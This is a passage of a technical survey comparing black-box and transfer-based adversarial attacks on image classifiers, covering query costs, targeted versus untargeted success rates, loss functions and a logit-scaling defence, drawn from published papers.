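With scores, the attacker can tell whether a small change helped even if the label stays the same. Some attacks use this to estimate the gradient. Testing each number in a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels separately would take 536,406 queries for a single gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* by adding random noise to the whole picture. They query 50 noisy copies, weight each noise pattern by the target's probability on that copy, and add up the results to approximate the gradient. The attack then proceeds like projected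 gradient descent.

Other attacks make random changes and keep the ones that help. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call theirs SimBA:

1. Pick an unused direction at random, such as one colour value of one pixel or a faint wave pattern across the picture.
2. Add a small step in that direction and query the model.
3. Keep the step if the correct label's probability has fallen. If it hasn't, try the opposite step.
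4. Repeat until the label changes.

The targeted version keeps steps that raise the target label's probability and continues until the model predicts that label. Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, works similarly but recolours a randomly placed square of pixels at each step, using the full budget. The squares shrink as the attack continues.

### Query counts for the two goals

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports untargeted and targeted results for several score-based attacks on Inception v3. The L∞ budget was 0.05, or about 13 grey levels out of 255. Untargeted attacks were allowed up to 10,000 queries per picture and targeted attacks up to 100,000. The reported averages cover only successful attacks.

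| Attack | Any wrong label: failures, average queries | Random target: failures, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957 | 7.5%, 25,341 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471 | 1.1%, 8,814 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722 | 0.0%, 7,184 |
| DFO-CMA | 0.8%, 630 | 0.0%, 6,662 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 4,584 |

The lower limit leaves out the slowest untargeted attacks, which lowers their average. For Square Attack, this can explain only part of the gap. Even if every picture it failed on had needed the full 100,000 queries, the untargeted average would be only about 500. The medians, which a few slow attacks hardly affect, were 24 queries for untargeted attacks and 2,859 for attacks with a random target.

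An attacker who accepts any wrong label can need very few queries. On another ImageNet network, VGG-16, Square Attack's untargeted median was one query, because its initial vertical stripes were often enough to change the label. These counts depend heavily on ε. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced ε to 4/255, the untargeted average on Inception v3 rose from 197 to 1,013 queries and the failure rate from 0.3 to 5.4 per cent.

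Targeted attacks can look easier than untargeted ones when the two are run with different settings. Under an L2 budget of 5, a version of SimBA failed on 35.5 per cent of images when any wrong label would do and on 25.5 per cent with random targets. But the targeted attack was allowed 60,000 queries instead of 10,000, and Andriushchenko and colleagues had tuned its step size.

Guo and colleagues did not fix the size of the change in their own tests, so a chosen label could require both more queries and a larger change. On ResNet-50, SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries and an L2 change of 3.98 to get any wrong label, and 7,899 queries and a change of 9.53 to get a randomly chosen one. The chosen label took 4.7 times as many queries and 2.4 times as much change. SimBA succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images for any wrong label, with a limit of 10,000 iterations, and on 100 per cent for a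 chosen label, with a limit of 30,000. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports a wider gap in queries on 100 ImageNet pictures, with 867 for any wrong label and 8,001 for a chosen one, at success rates of 100 per cent and over 98 per cent respectively.

### Starting from the target class

Ilyas and colleagues measured what an attacker loses when the model returns less information. They attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels and an L∞ budget of 0.05, but did not count queries for untargeted attacks. The last column uses the 2019 price of Google's image-labelling service, which Guo and colleagues give as $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

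| The model returns | Success | Median queries | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

The last row rests on 100 pictures and the others on 1,000.

If the model returns only a label, small changes to a picture of a beagle keep producing the answer "beagle". *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) explains that the label can change only near a border between labels, so elsewhere it doesn't show which direction to take. A decision-based attack therefore usually starts with a picture that already has an acceptable wrong label and moves it towards the original.

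An untargeted attack can start from random noise. Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random and try again if the model gives the correct label. But the model is unlikely to label noise "fire engine", and the attacker can't tell from its answers whether a change has brought that label closer. The targeted attacker therefore starts with a picture that the model already labels "fire engine", such as a photograph of one, and gradually makes it look like the beagle while keeping the label.

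Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack does this with random steps. Each step moves the picture sideways, keeping its distance from the original the same, and then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the result only if the model still gives an acceptable label, and it shortens its steps when too many fail. In one example, it started with a Dalmatian and worked towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the model still labelled the picture "Dalmatian". Finding the smallest possible change takes far more queries, an average of 1.2 million for an untargeted attack on ResNet-50.

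Ilyas and colleagues also start from a picture of the target class when they cannot see all the probabilities. When the model returns only labels, they estimate the missing score by adding slight random noise to the current picture many times and counting how often the model still returns the target label. A higher count means the picture is probably further inside the target region. Each estimate takes many queries, which helps explain the 2.7 million queries.

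The Boundary Attack starts from an input that already achieves the attacker's goal, so its success rate means little unless distance is limited. A better measure is the distance it reaches after a fixed number of queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses this measure to compare both goals at 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. Brendel and colleagues instead let the attack run until it stopped improving. The table converts their median squared distances into a typical change per pixel value, in grey levels, and shows the best result from the white-box attacks they tried for comparison.

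| Network | Boundary Attack: any wrong label, chosen label | White-box: any wrong label, chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15, 21 | 12, 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.60, 1.5 | 0.61, 1.4 |
| ImageNet (VGG-19) | 0.14, 0.80 | 0.11, 0.61 |

The target was a random class on ImageNet and the next class in the list on the other two datasets. On VGG-19, reaching the chosen label required 5.8 times as much change as reaching any wrong label with the Boundary Attack, and 5.5 times as much with white-box access. An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries, but in these tests the ratio of the two distances was about the same as with white-box access.

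Recent decision-based attacks still follow this pattern. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the usual two stages. The attacker first picks a direction from the original picture and finds the border along it by binary search, which halves the interval with each query. The attacker then adjusts the direction to bring the border closer. The 2025 work on ray search also uses gradients from substitute models to choose better directions. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, assumes that the attacker has at least one picture that the model correctly assigns to the target class. Such a picture is easy to find for "fire engine", but someone who wants a face recognition system to identify them as a particular person would need a usable photograph of that person.

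### Class drift

An untargeted attack that only lowers the correct label's probability can waste queries. Because it isn't aimed at a particular wrong label, it may raise the probability of one for a while and then another, without making any of them the top prediction. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this class drift in *Opportunistic Target Selection*.

The four-class model from earlier, with logits of 5 for beagle, 4 for basset hound, 2 for fox and 0 for fire engine, shows how this happens. Suppose a random step raises fox from 2 to 3 and changes no other logit. The probability of "beagle" falls from 70 to 66 per cent, so SimBA keeps the step. But beagle still leads basset hound, its nearest rival, by 1 logit, so the label is no closer to changing. An attack with a margin loss would reject the step and avoids most drift in the same way, because the loss measures the correct class's lead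 over its strongest rival.

Tariolle and Yger's remedy is to run the untargeted attack for a few iterations, then fix the target as the wrong class with the highest probability at that point. They tested this on five standard ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images each and an L∞ budget of 8/255. SimBA and Square Attack had 10,000 iterations per image, and Bandits, which estimates gradients, had 5,000. They ran Square Attack with cross-entropy instead of its usual margin loss to make it prone to drift. The table shows success rates without and with the early choice of target.

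| Network | SimBA | Square Attack, cross-entropy | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% → 78% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% → 90% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 49% → 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% → 70% | 81% → 94% | 25% → 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% → 52% | 100% → 100% | 28% → 24% |

The gains are large only on ResNet-50. Tariolle and Yger repeated that test with five random seeds and a limit of 15,000 iterations and found a significant improvement every time, so the attack's randomness probably doesn't explain the gains. The sample of pictures is small, though, and SimBA's gain on ViT-B/16 is six pictures.

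For comparison, they also targeted from the start the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached, which a real attacker could not know in advance. On ResNet-50 this gave 70 per cent for SimBA and 95 per cent for Square Attack, almost the same as the early choice. The two ways of choosing a target often gave different classes, so the attacker needs a class within reach, but not necessarily the one the untargeted attack would have reached.

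Attacks aimed at a random class succeeded much less often than attacks with no target. On ResNet-50, success fell from 43 to 14 per cent for SimBA and from 81 to 53 per cent for Square Attack. In Tariolle and Yger's algorithm, the attack stops at any wrong label and the target only guides the search, as in white-box tests with several targets. If they counted success the same way here, the model gave the randomly chosen label on at most 14 per cent of pictures under SimBA and 53 per cent under Square Attack.

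Those random-target runs may also have had more than 10,000 iterations, since SimBA with an early choice of target reached 80 per cent instead of 70 in the same tests. If so, the drop at equal budgets would be at least as large.

The untargeted phase adds little. SimBA reached 79 per cent when it targeted the highest-scoring wrong class on the original picture from the start, and 80 per cent after a short untargeted phase. Square Attack reached 96 per cent either way, though five untargeted iterations raised it to 99 per cent, probably because its large squares can change which wrong class scores highest. Switching at any point between 5 and 500 iterations made no significant difference.

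### When an early target doesn't help

With its usual margin loss, Square Attack did no better when it chose a target label early. On ResNet-50, with 15,000 iterations, it succeeded on 98.7 per cent of pictures either way. With cross-entropy loss, choosing a target early raised the success rate from 85 to 98 per cent. Early targeting therefore did little more than make up for cross-entropy's lower success rate.

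Tariolle and Yger argue that their method remains useful because the margin loss needs logits at every step, and some attackers see only probabilities. An attacker who sees two probabilities can calculate the logit difference from their ratio, which weakens this argument. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) used a margin loss for untargeted attacks with SimBA.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that cross-entropy instead needed fewer queries than the margin loss. The class to raise is fixed in a targeted attack, but the margin loss compares it with only the strongest of the other classes. With 1,000 classes, the strongest one keeps changing, and the researchers suspect that steps against one class undo steps against another. Cross-entropy takes all the classes into account at once.

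Bandits did not benefit from an early target on any network, and on VGG-16 its success rate fell by 8 percentage points. None of the differences in iterations was statistically significant. Tariolle and Yger think this is because estimating a gradient already gives the attack a consistent direction. Aiming at the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached didn't help either, so a poor choice of target is unlikely to be the cause. Over all five networks, the success rate was 35 per cent with that target and 37 per cent without one.

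They also tested 50 pictures on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found no significant difference between attacks with and without a target. SimBA succeeded on 22 to 28 per cent of the pictures and Square Attack on 56 to 70 per cent. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, most pictures either changed label within 100 iterations or never did. Only nine or ten changed later, and those are the pictures where a better direction could save many queries. With so few of them, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also covered only one kind of defence, and all the experiments used ImageNet. With ten classes instead of 1,000, an attack has fewer wrong labels to drift between, so an early target would probably help less.

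### Random logit scaling

A defender can interfere with score-based attacks by making the scores unreliable. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor before the model converts them to probabilities. The same class keeps the highest logit, so accuracy doesn't change, but the margin the attacker sees varies from query to query. Suppose a step reduces beagle's lead over basset hound from 1 logit to 0.9. If the random factor is 1 before the step and 1.5 after it, the lead appears to grow from 1 to 1.35, and the attacker discards a useful step. This also affects targeted attacks, because they too compare scores from different queries.

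Dashtbani and colleagues report that the defence improved robustness against Square Attack by up to 80 per cent in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker can average the scores over repeated queries, but this increases the number of queries the attack needs. In principle, an attacker who sees all the probabilities could also use the DLR loss, which such scaling does not change. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has no effect on decision-based attacks, because it never changes the label.

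## Why a chosen wrong label seldom carries over to another model

An attacker who can neither see inside a model nor query it has to build the adversarial example on another model, the source model, and then try it on the victim model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that about 80 per cent of untargeted examples made on one ImageNet network also fooled another, but fewer than 2 per cent of targeted examples made the other network give the chosen label. Attacks have since improved greatly. In a benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the best attack made other convolutional networks give the chosen label 83 per cent of the time, though most of the others succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time.

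### Two transfer rates

Suppose an attacker alters 100 photographs of beagles to make a source model label them "fire engine", and succeeds with 80. The victim model mislabels 50 of the 100, but only 4 as "fire engine". The untargeted transfer rate is 50 per cent and the targeted transfer rate is 4 per cent.

Papers divide by different totals when they calculate how often an attack transfers. Liu and colleagues include all the altered pictures. They report the victim's accuracy and the percentage of pictures that get the target label, which they call the matching rate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only the pictures that already worked on the source model. If the 4 "fire engines" were among the 80 successes, the targeted rate by this method would be 5 per cent.

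A paper that reports only a "fooling rate", the percentage of pictures given any wrong label, would report 50 per cent for this attack, although the attacker got the wanted answer only 4 times. The 2026 benchmark can also confuse readers, because Wang and colleagues give a single formula for attack success, and it counts any wrong label. Most of their results for targeted attacks must count the target label instead, since nearly all of those attacks score between 0 and 0.3 per cent against an adversarially trained network, while even the weakest untargeted attacks score at least 38 per cent.

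### Five networks and 100 photographs

Liu and colleagues used five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They took 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly and gave each one a target label far in meaning from the true one. They ran the attack on one network for 100 gradient steps, with no penalty for distance from the original photograph, and tested the resulting images on the other four.

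They also attacked four networks at once and tried the result on the fifth. This ensemble attack averages the probabilities that the four networks give the target and minimises

−log( (p_t¹ + p_t² + p_t³ + p_t⁴) / 4 ).

The table gives the success rates on each victim. The single-source columns average the results over the four possible source networks.

| Victim | One source: any wrong label, target label | Four sources: any wrong label, target label |
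|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 74%, 2.5% | 100%, 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 78%, 1.5% | 99%, 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 78%, 1.5% | 98%, 46% |
| VGG-16 | 80%, 1.3% | 94%, 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 89%, 1.0% | 95%, 11% |

A network can be easy to fool and still rarely give the label the attacker chose. When the attack used a single source network, GoogLeNet made the most errors of the five networks and gave the target label least often. Under the ensemble attack, the ResNets gave the target label more often than the other two networks, probably because two of the four source networks were also ResNets.

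These attacks changed the pictures heavily, typically by about 23 grey levels per pixel value when they used a single source network. White-box attacks on ImageNet need about one level, even for hard targets. When Liu and colleagues reduced the untargeted changes to between one and two levels, the other networks mislabelled at most 16 per cent of the pictures.

A larger change did not help the target label to transfer. With a single source and a typical change of 31 levels, the average matching rate was only 1.5 per cent. The ensemble attack changed the images by about as much, so its success came from the additional source networks. The networks were still 67 to 86 per cent accurate on images with random noise of about 24 levels. In a similar test, random noise never produced the target label.

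Liu and colleagues also sent 400 adversarial pictures, half of them targeted, to Clarifai, a company that sells image labelling. They didn't know Clarifai's model or its training data. Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged by eye whether an answer was close to the target.

| Targeted pictures built on | Label unrelated to the true subject | Label close to the target |
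|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% |

In one success, the original picture showed a rosehip and the target label was "stupa", a Buddhist monument. Clarifai returned the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Pictures built on four networks got labels close to the target from Clarifai 18 per cent of the time. They got the exact target label from ResNet-152 38 per cent of the time, even though an exact match is a stricter standard.

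### Models agree more about nearby classes than distant ones

One explanation is that different networks place the border around the correct class in much the same position but arrange the classes beyond it differently. An altered input that crosses the border on the source model then probably crosses it on the victim model too, but may get a different wrong label there.

Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern around a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the photograph by varying amounts in two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded five networks' labels at every point. The region labeled correctly had nearly the same borders for all five networks. Along the gradient, the first wrong label was "orange" for all three ResNets, but farther from the original photograph even the ResNets disagreed with one another.

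The same maps help explain why a one-step attack seldom reaches a chosen label. Each network gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels over the whole area. A one-step attack searches along a single line, and most target classes may not occur on it. Liu and colleagues found that such attacks mostly failed to produce the target label even on the source model.

The errors on all 100 photographs follow the same pattern as that one. In the untargeted test with VGG-16 as the source, each of the other networks gave 15 to 19 of the pictures the same wrong label as VGG-16. When Liu and colleagues instead chose distant labels in advance, the other networks gave the chosen label to only one or two pictures. A wrong label can therefore carry over fairly often if the attacker accepts whichever one the source model produces.

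*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also found that strong targeted transfer was rare. The expected transfer rate averaged 2 per cent over the inputs tested, and no input had a rate above 60 per cent.

The number of possible outputs may also matter. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, proposes that the more precisely an attack specifies the output, the less well it transfers. A target on CIFAR-10 is one of 10 labels, while a target of five English words is one of about 10²⁶ possible sequences.

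### Perturbations that fit the source model too closely

Overfitting is another explanation. An attack that follows one network's gradients for many steps can come to depend on details unique to that network. The attack then succeeds on the source model without raising other models' scores for the target class.

Attacks that vary the source model or the picture should reduce this problem, and they do improve targeted transfer. Liu and colleagues' ensemble attack varies the model. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) compared three less compute-intensive additions to an iterative attack on a single network: momentum, a smoothed gradient that makes the change less sensitive to small shifts of the picture, and random resizing and padding of the picture before each gradient computation.

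Only random resizing gave substantial targeted transfer by itself, though combining all three techniques worked best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gradients computed on constantly varying versions of the picture are less specific to the source model. Momentum steadies the search but doesn't make its direction more general.

Adjusting a finished example can also help. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes adversarial examples using features from the source network's middle layers. For a cross-entropy attack with random targets, this raised the success rate from 11.3 to 50.3 per cent when DenseNet-121 was the source and VGG-16 the victim. With ResNet-50 as the source and Inception v3 as the victim, the rate rose from 3.9 to 13.6 per cent.

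### The fading gradient

The loss function may also stop the attack from improving. A targeted attack with the cross-entropy loss minimises −log p_t, where p_t is the source model's probability for the target. Written in logits, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −Z_t + log Σ_j e^(Z_j).

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

∂L/∂Z_t = −1 + e^(Z_t) / Σ_j e^(Z_j) = p_t − 1.

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target label's logit, Z_t, is −0.5 when the source model gives that label a probability p_t of 0.5, but only −0.01 when p_t is 0.99. The attack therefore pushes less towards the target as the source model becomes confident, even if the victim model still gives another label. Zhao and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the logit loss, L = −Z_t, whose derivative is always −1. The attack can then keep raising the target's logit long after the source model predicts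 the target label.

The shrinking derivative cannot be the whole reason, however. Zhao and colleagues' attack moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Its momentum rule also divides each new gradient by that gradient's total size. Making every entry a hundred times smaller would therefore leave the steps unchanged, apart from rounding errors.

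The two losses also point in different directions. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the picture is

∇L = (1 − p_t) · (Σ_{j≠t} q_j ∇Z_j − ∇Z_t), where q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t).

Only the factor in front fades. The expression in brackets raises the target label's logit and lowers those of its rivals, giving most weight to the rivals with the highest probability under the source model. The logit loss only raises the target's logit. If the victim model ranks different rivals highest, part of the perturbation that cross-entropy uses to lower the source model's top rivals may be wasted.

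One comparison by Zhao and colleagues fits this reading. The Carlini-Wagner loss also has a constant derivative for the target's logit until it reaches the required margin, but with ResNet-50 as the source it did about 20 per cent worse than the plain logit loss. Zhao and colleagues suspect that suppressing other classes makes it harder to raise the target's logit.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by 5. If the target leads a single rival by 5 logits, 1 − p_t is normally 0.007. After the division, the lead is 1 logit and 1 − p_t is 0.27. The paper tested this loss on generators, which are networks trained to turn any picture into an adversarial example for a given target. Results improved greatly, and an average of 92 per cent of ImageNet pictures received the target label. This supports the idea that a saturated loss limits attacks. It doesn't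 show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient's size and how much from its direction, because dividing the logits also spreads the weight more evenly over the rivals.

### More steps and a plain logit loss

Before Zhao and colleagues' work, researchers typically stopped targeted transfer attacks after 20 steps or fewer, a habit taken from untargeted attacks, which reach their best transfer rate quickly. Zhao and colleagues showed that targeted attacks need far more steps. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, the target labels supplied with them and an L∞ budget of 16 grey levels. The table gives targeted transfer rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps with momentum, smoothing and random resizing combined.

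| Source and victim | Cross-entropy: 20, 100, 300 steps | Logit loss: 20, 100, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9%, 39.4%, 42.6% | 29.3%, 63.3%, 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3%, 27.3%, 30.4% | 24.0%, 55.7%, 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 2.4%, 3.8%, 4.1% | 3.0%, 7.2%, 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1%, 17.3%, 19.4% | 17.2%, 39.7%, 43.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.7%, 0.4%, 0.6% | 3.3%, 8.7%, 11.2% |
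| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.6%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 0.8%, 1.6%, 2.9% |

When attacks built on ResNet-50 are tested on DenseNet-121, the logit loss produces the target label more often than the other loss, by 2.4 percentage points after 20 steps and by 30 points after 300. A researcher who stopped at 20 steps would have concluded that the choice of loss hardly mattered. Testing on the source model would not have shown the difference either, because both losses produced the target label there every time.

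Zhao and colleagues argue that a limit of 20 steps has no basis in real threats either. A 100-step attack took about one second per picture on a single graphics processor, and an attacker with their own copy of a source model can run the attack for as long as they like.

Liu and colleagues had already used 100 steps, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain the very low rates of 2016. Their attack did not resize the pictures at random, which may have mattered more.

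The choice of source model matters at least as much as the choice of loss. With the logit loss and 300 steps, VGG-16 gave the target label to 62.7 per cent of examples made on ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 gave it to only 11.2 per cent of examples made on VGG-16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which carry signals past some of a network's layers, help to produce examples that transfer.

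### High-scoring labels and least-likely targets

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, looked at which labels the second model assigns when targeted transfer fails. In one example, ResNet-50 correctly labelled a picture of a bulbul, a songbird, with a probability of 0.96. An attack aimed at "church" reduced that probability to zero. But Inception v3 labelled the altered picture "bulbul" with a probability of 0.87.

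Other labels carry over as well. Zeng and colleagues ranked the classes by their scores on ResNet-50, leaving out the correct one, and compared those ranked 2 to 500 with those ranked 501 to 1,000. The higher-ranked group also had higher average confidence on Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, both before and after the attack. The comparison is coarse, because an average over 499 classes doesn't show whether the class ranked second on the source model also ranks high on the victim model. But it suggests that an unlikely target starts with lower confidence on both models.

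Zhao and colleagues had already called for tests with low-ranked target classes. Zeng and colleagues ran 200-step attacks with random targets and then with the least likely class for each original picture.

| Source and victim | Cross-entropy: random, least likely | Logit loss: random, least likely |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.9%, 25.8% | 70.0%, 51.6% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 30.5%, 15.0% | 61.9%, 38.6% |
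| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | 3.9%, 1.3% | 9.1%, 3.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 19.0%, 6.5% | 42.6%, 22.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 0.3%, 0.0% | 10.2%, 2.8% |
| Inception v3 to ResNet-50 | 1.8%, 1.8% | 2.4%, 3.8% |

Across the nine model pairs where Inception v3 was not the source, the average success rate with the logit loss fell from 28 per cent for random targets to 16 per cent for least-likely ones. With cross-entropy, it fell from 13 to 6 per cent. In Zhang and Wu's white-box tests, forcing the lowest-scoring labels took only slightly larger changes to the input than forcing random ones, so choosing an unlikely target seems to hinder the attacker more when they cannot inspect the victim model.

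Inception v3 was an exception among the source models, since least-likely targets transferred from it slightly better than random ones did. Zeng and colleagues found that the original label returned less often in those cases, though they don't explain why. Transfer rates were so low that, from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, the two kinds of target differed by about 14 pictures out of 1,000.

Zeng and colleagues used these findings to design a two-stage attack. For the first 150 steps, it maximises Z_t − 0.2 · Z_y, which raises the target label's score and lowers the correct label's score. It then finds the ten other labels with the highest scores and lowers those scores for the last 50 steps. Some of these labels may resemble the target, as "jay" resembles "bulbul", so the attack removes the part of their gradient that would work against the main objective.

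The gain over the plain logit loss was modest. The success rate for random targets rose from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent when transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, and from 9.1 to 9.6 per cent when transferring from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. High-scoring labels on the source model therefore account for some failures, but most failures remain after those labels are suppressed.

Adding source models helped much more. When Zeng and colleagues attacked three of the four networks and tested on the fourth, the average rate with random targets was 58 per cent for cross-entropy and 65 per cent for the logit loss. The relative difference between the losses was smaller than with a single source, perhaps because the additional models already prevent much of the overfitting.

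Transfer also depends on the budget. In a separate test with ten target classes, DenseNet-121 gave the target label to 75 per cent of the examples made on ResNet-50 with the logit loss at a budget of 16 grey levels, 49 per cent at 8 and 13 per cent at 4. High transfer rates at 16 levels are therefore little guide to how often an attack will transfer when the change has to be very faint.

### Convolutional networks and transformers since 2025

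The models attacked so far were all convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and relates every patch to all the others. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) used the logit loss on ResNet-50, and three transformers, ViT, PiT and Visformer, gave the target label on 2.7, 6.0 and 16.0 per cent of the pictures. Its new method, which works on many small regions of the picture instead of only the picture as a whole, raised these rates to 9.2, 13.4 and 32.2 per cent.

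Wang and colleagues' benchmark tests untargeted and targeted attacks on the same victim models. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 pictures, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and gave untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted attacks 300. Five of the attacks they class as input transformations appear in both sets of results. STM mixes in versions of the picture in other styles, DeCoWA warps it, BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it, L2T learns which combination of transformations to use at each step, and OPS combines transformations with random perturbations.

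The table averages results over three convolutional victims (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Each cell gives the rate for any wrong label, then the rate for the chosen label.

| Attack | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 89%, 17% | 72%, 14% | 57%, 3% |
| DeCoWA | 97%, 19% | 70%, 31% | 60%, 7% |
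| BSR | 94%, 23% | 77%, 30% | 54%, 4% |
| OPS | 99%, 24% | 95%, 23% | 91%, 13% |
| L2T | 93%, 83% | 80%, 74% | 63%, 42% |

With four of these attacks, a chosen label is still much harder to transfer than any wrong label, even with 30 times as many steps. L2T nearly closes the gap on most victim models, although it was not designed specifically for targeted attacks. But a good untargeted attack may not be a good targeted one. OPS caused the most errors on every victim model, yet it made the convolutional networks predict the chosen label less than a third as often as L2T did.

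A chosen label is not always harder to transfer to transformers than to convolutional networks. The DeCoWA and BSR attacks did better on the transformers, mainly because of Visformer, which combines both designs and gave the chosen label more than half the time. Of the seven victim models, ViT was the most resistant to each of the five attacks.

Wang and colleagues say that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform the others, and they single out the method from *Everywhere Attack* as the best among those that transform the input. In their own results, however, L2T produced the target label on 56.6 per cent of pictures, averaged over all the networks and defences, compared with 41.3 per cent for the *Everywhere Attack* method. They also claim that attacks on a network's intermediate features consistently beat attacks on its logits. One feature attack, which mixes in features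 from clean pictures, did much better than the plain logit loss, but two others they cite had lower averages.

Wang and colleagues' results probably understate how well the logit loss transfers, because their attack often failed even on ResNet-50, the source model. It got the target label there on only 57.2 per cent of pictures, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found perfect success. On VGG-16 its rate was 22.8 per cent, compared with 62.7 per cent in the earlier tests. Wang and colleagues used smaller pictures and smaller steps, and perhaps also different network weights.

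Ensembles do not always solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' method to four convolutional networks and tested the resulting examples on four transformers. The transformers mislabelled 54 per cent of the untargeted examples on average, but gave the chosen label to only 0.6 per cent of the targeted ones. With a newer method, which samples many variants of one source network, the transformers gave the chosen label 41 per cent of the time.

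Adversarial training stopped nearly all targeted transfer in the benchmark. Against an adversarially trained network, L2T produced the target label on 0.2 per cent of pictures, and no other attack except OPS exceeded 0.3 per cent. The reported rate for OPS is 45.2 per cent, which looks doubtful because OPS produced the target label on only 13 to 34 per cent of pictures against ordinary networks. The OPS results on defended models may count any wrong label as a success, as the benchmark's formula does.

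## Whether a larger confidence margin helps an attack transfer

The borders between labels lie in slightly different places in different models, so an adversarial example that barely crosses the source model's border may not cross the victim's. A common hypothesis is therefore that an example deeper inside the wrong region, with a larger margin on the source model, is more likely to cause the same error on the victim. Experiments on handwritten digits support this to some extent. But a larger margin normally requires a larger perturbation, which could improve transfer by itself.

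### From an ordinary network to a distilled one

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training digits. They made adversarial examples on one network, with the confidence margin κ set between 0 and 40, and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, then stayed close to 100 per cent.

When the victim was a network trained with defensive distillation, the transfer rate reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40. Part of the reason may be that the distilled network's decision boundaries are farther from the inputs. In white-box attacks with random targets, the mean L2 distance was 2.2 for the distilled network and 1.76 for the ordinary one. The distilled network's inflated logits can't explain the result, because κ measures the margin on the source model, which was an ordinary network in both tests.

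Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any new defence by checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples made on an unprotected network also fool the defended one. Hiding the defended network's gradients gives little protection if an attacker can train an unprotected network and reuse the examples that fool it.

Carlini and Wagner drew separate curves for untargeted and targeted transfer. For the same set of examples, the targeted curve can't be higher than the untargeted one. But they describe a straight rise and a plateau without distinguishing between the curves, so the margins of 20 and 40 are not necessarily the ones needed to transfer a chosen label.

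Chen and colleagues repeated the distillation test in 2017 and separated the targets by difficulty. The table gives their transfer rates for the Carlini-Wagner attack, followed by the mean L2 change of the examples that transferred.

| κ | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4%, 1.10 | 1.1%, 1.03 | 0% |
| 10 | 42.2%, 2.03 | 6.5%, 2.00 | 0% |
| 20 | 92.9%, 2.67 | 44.4%, 3.32 | 2.4%, 4.71 |
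| 30 | 99.8%, 2.83 | 78.1%, 4.15 | 23.0%, 6.92 |
| 40 | 100%, 3.26 | 87.4%, 4.98 | 21.0%, 9.09 |
| 50 | 100%, 3.89 | 80.6%, 5.64 | 0.5%, 10.80 |
| 60 | 100%, 4.70 | 67.9%, 6.40 | 0% |

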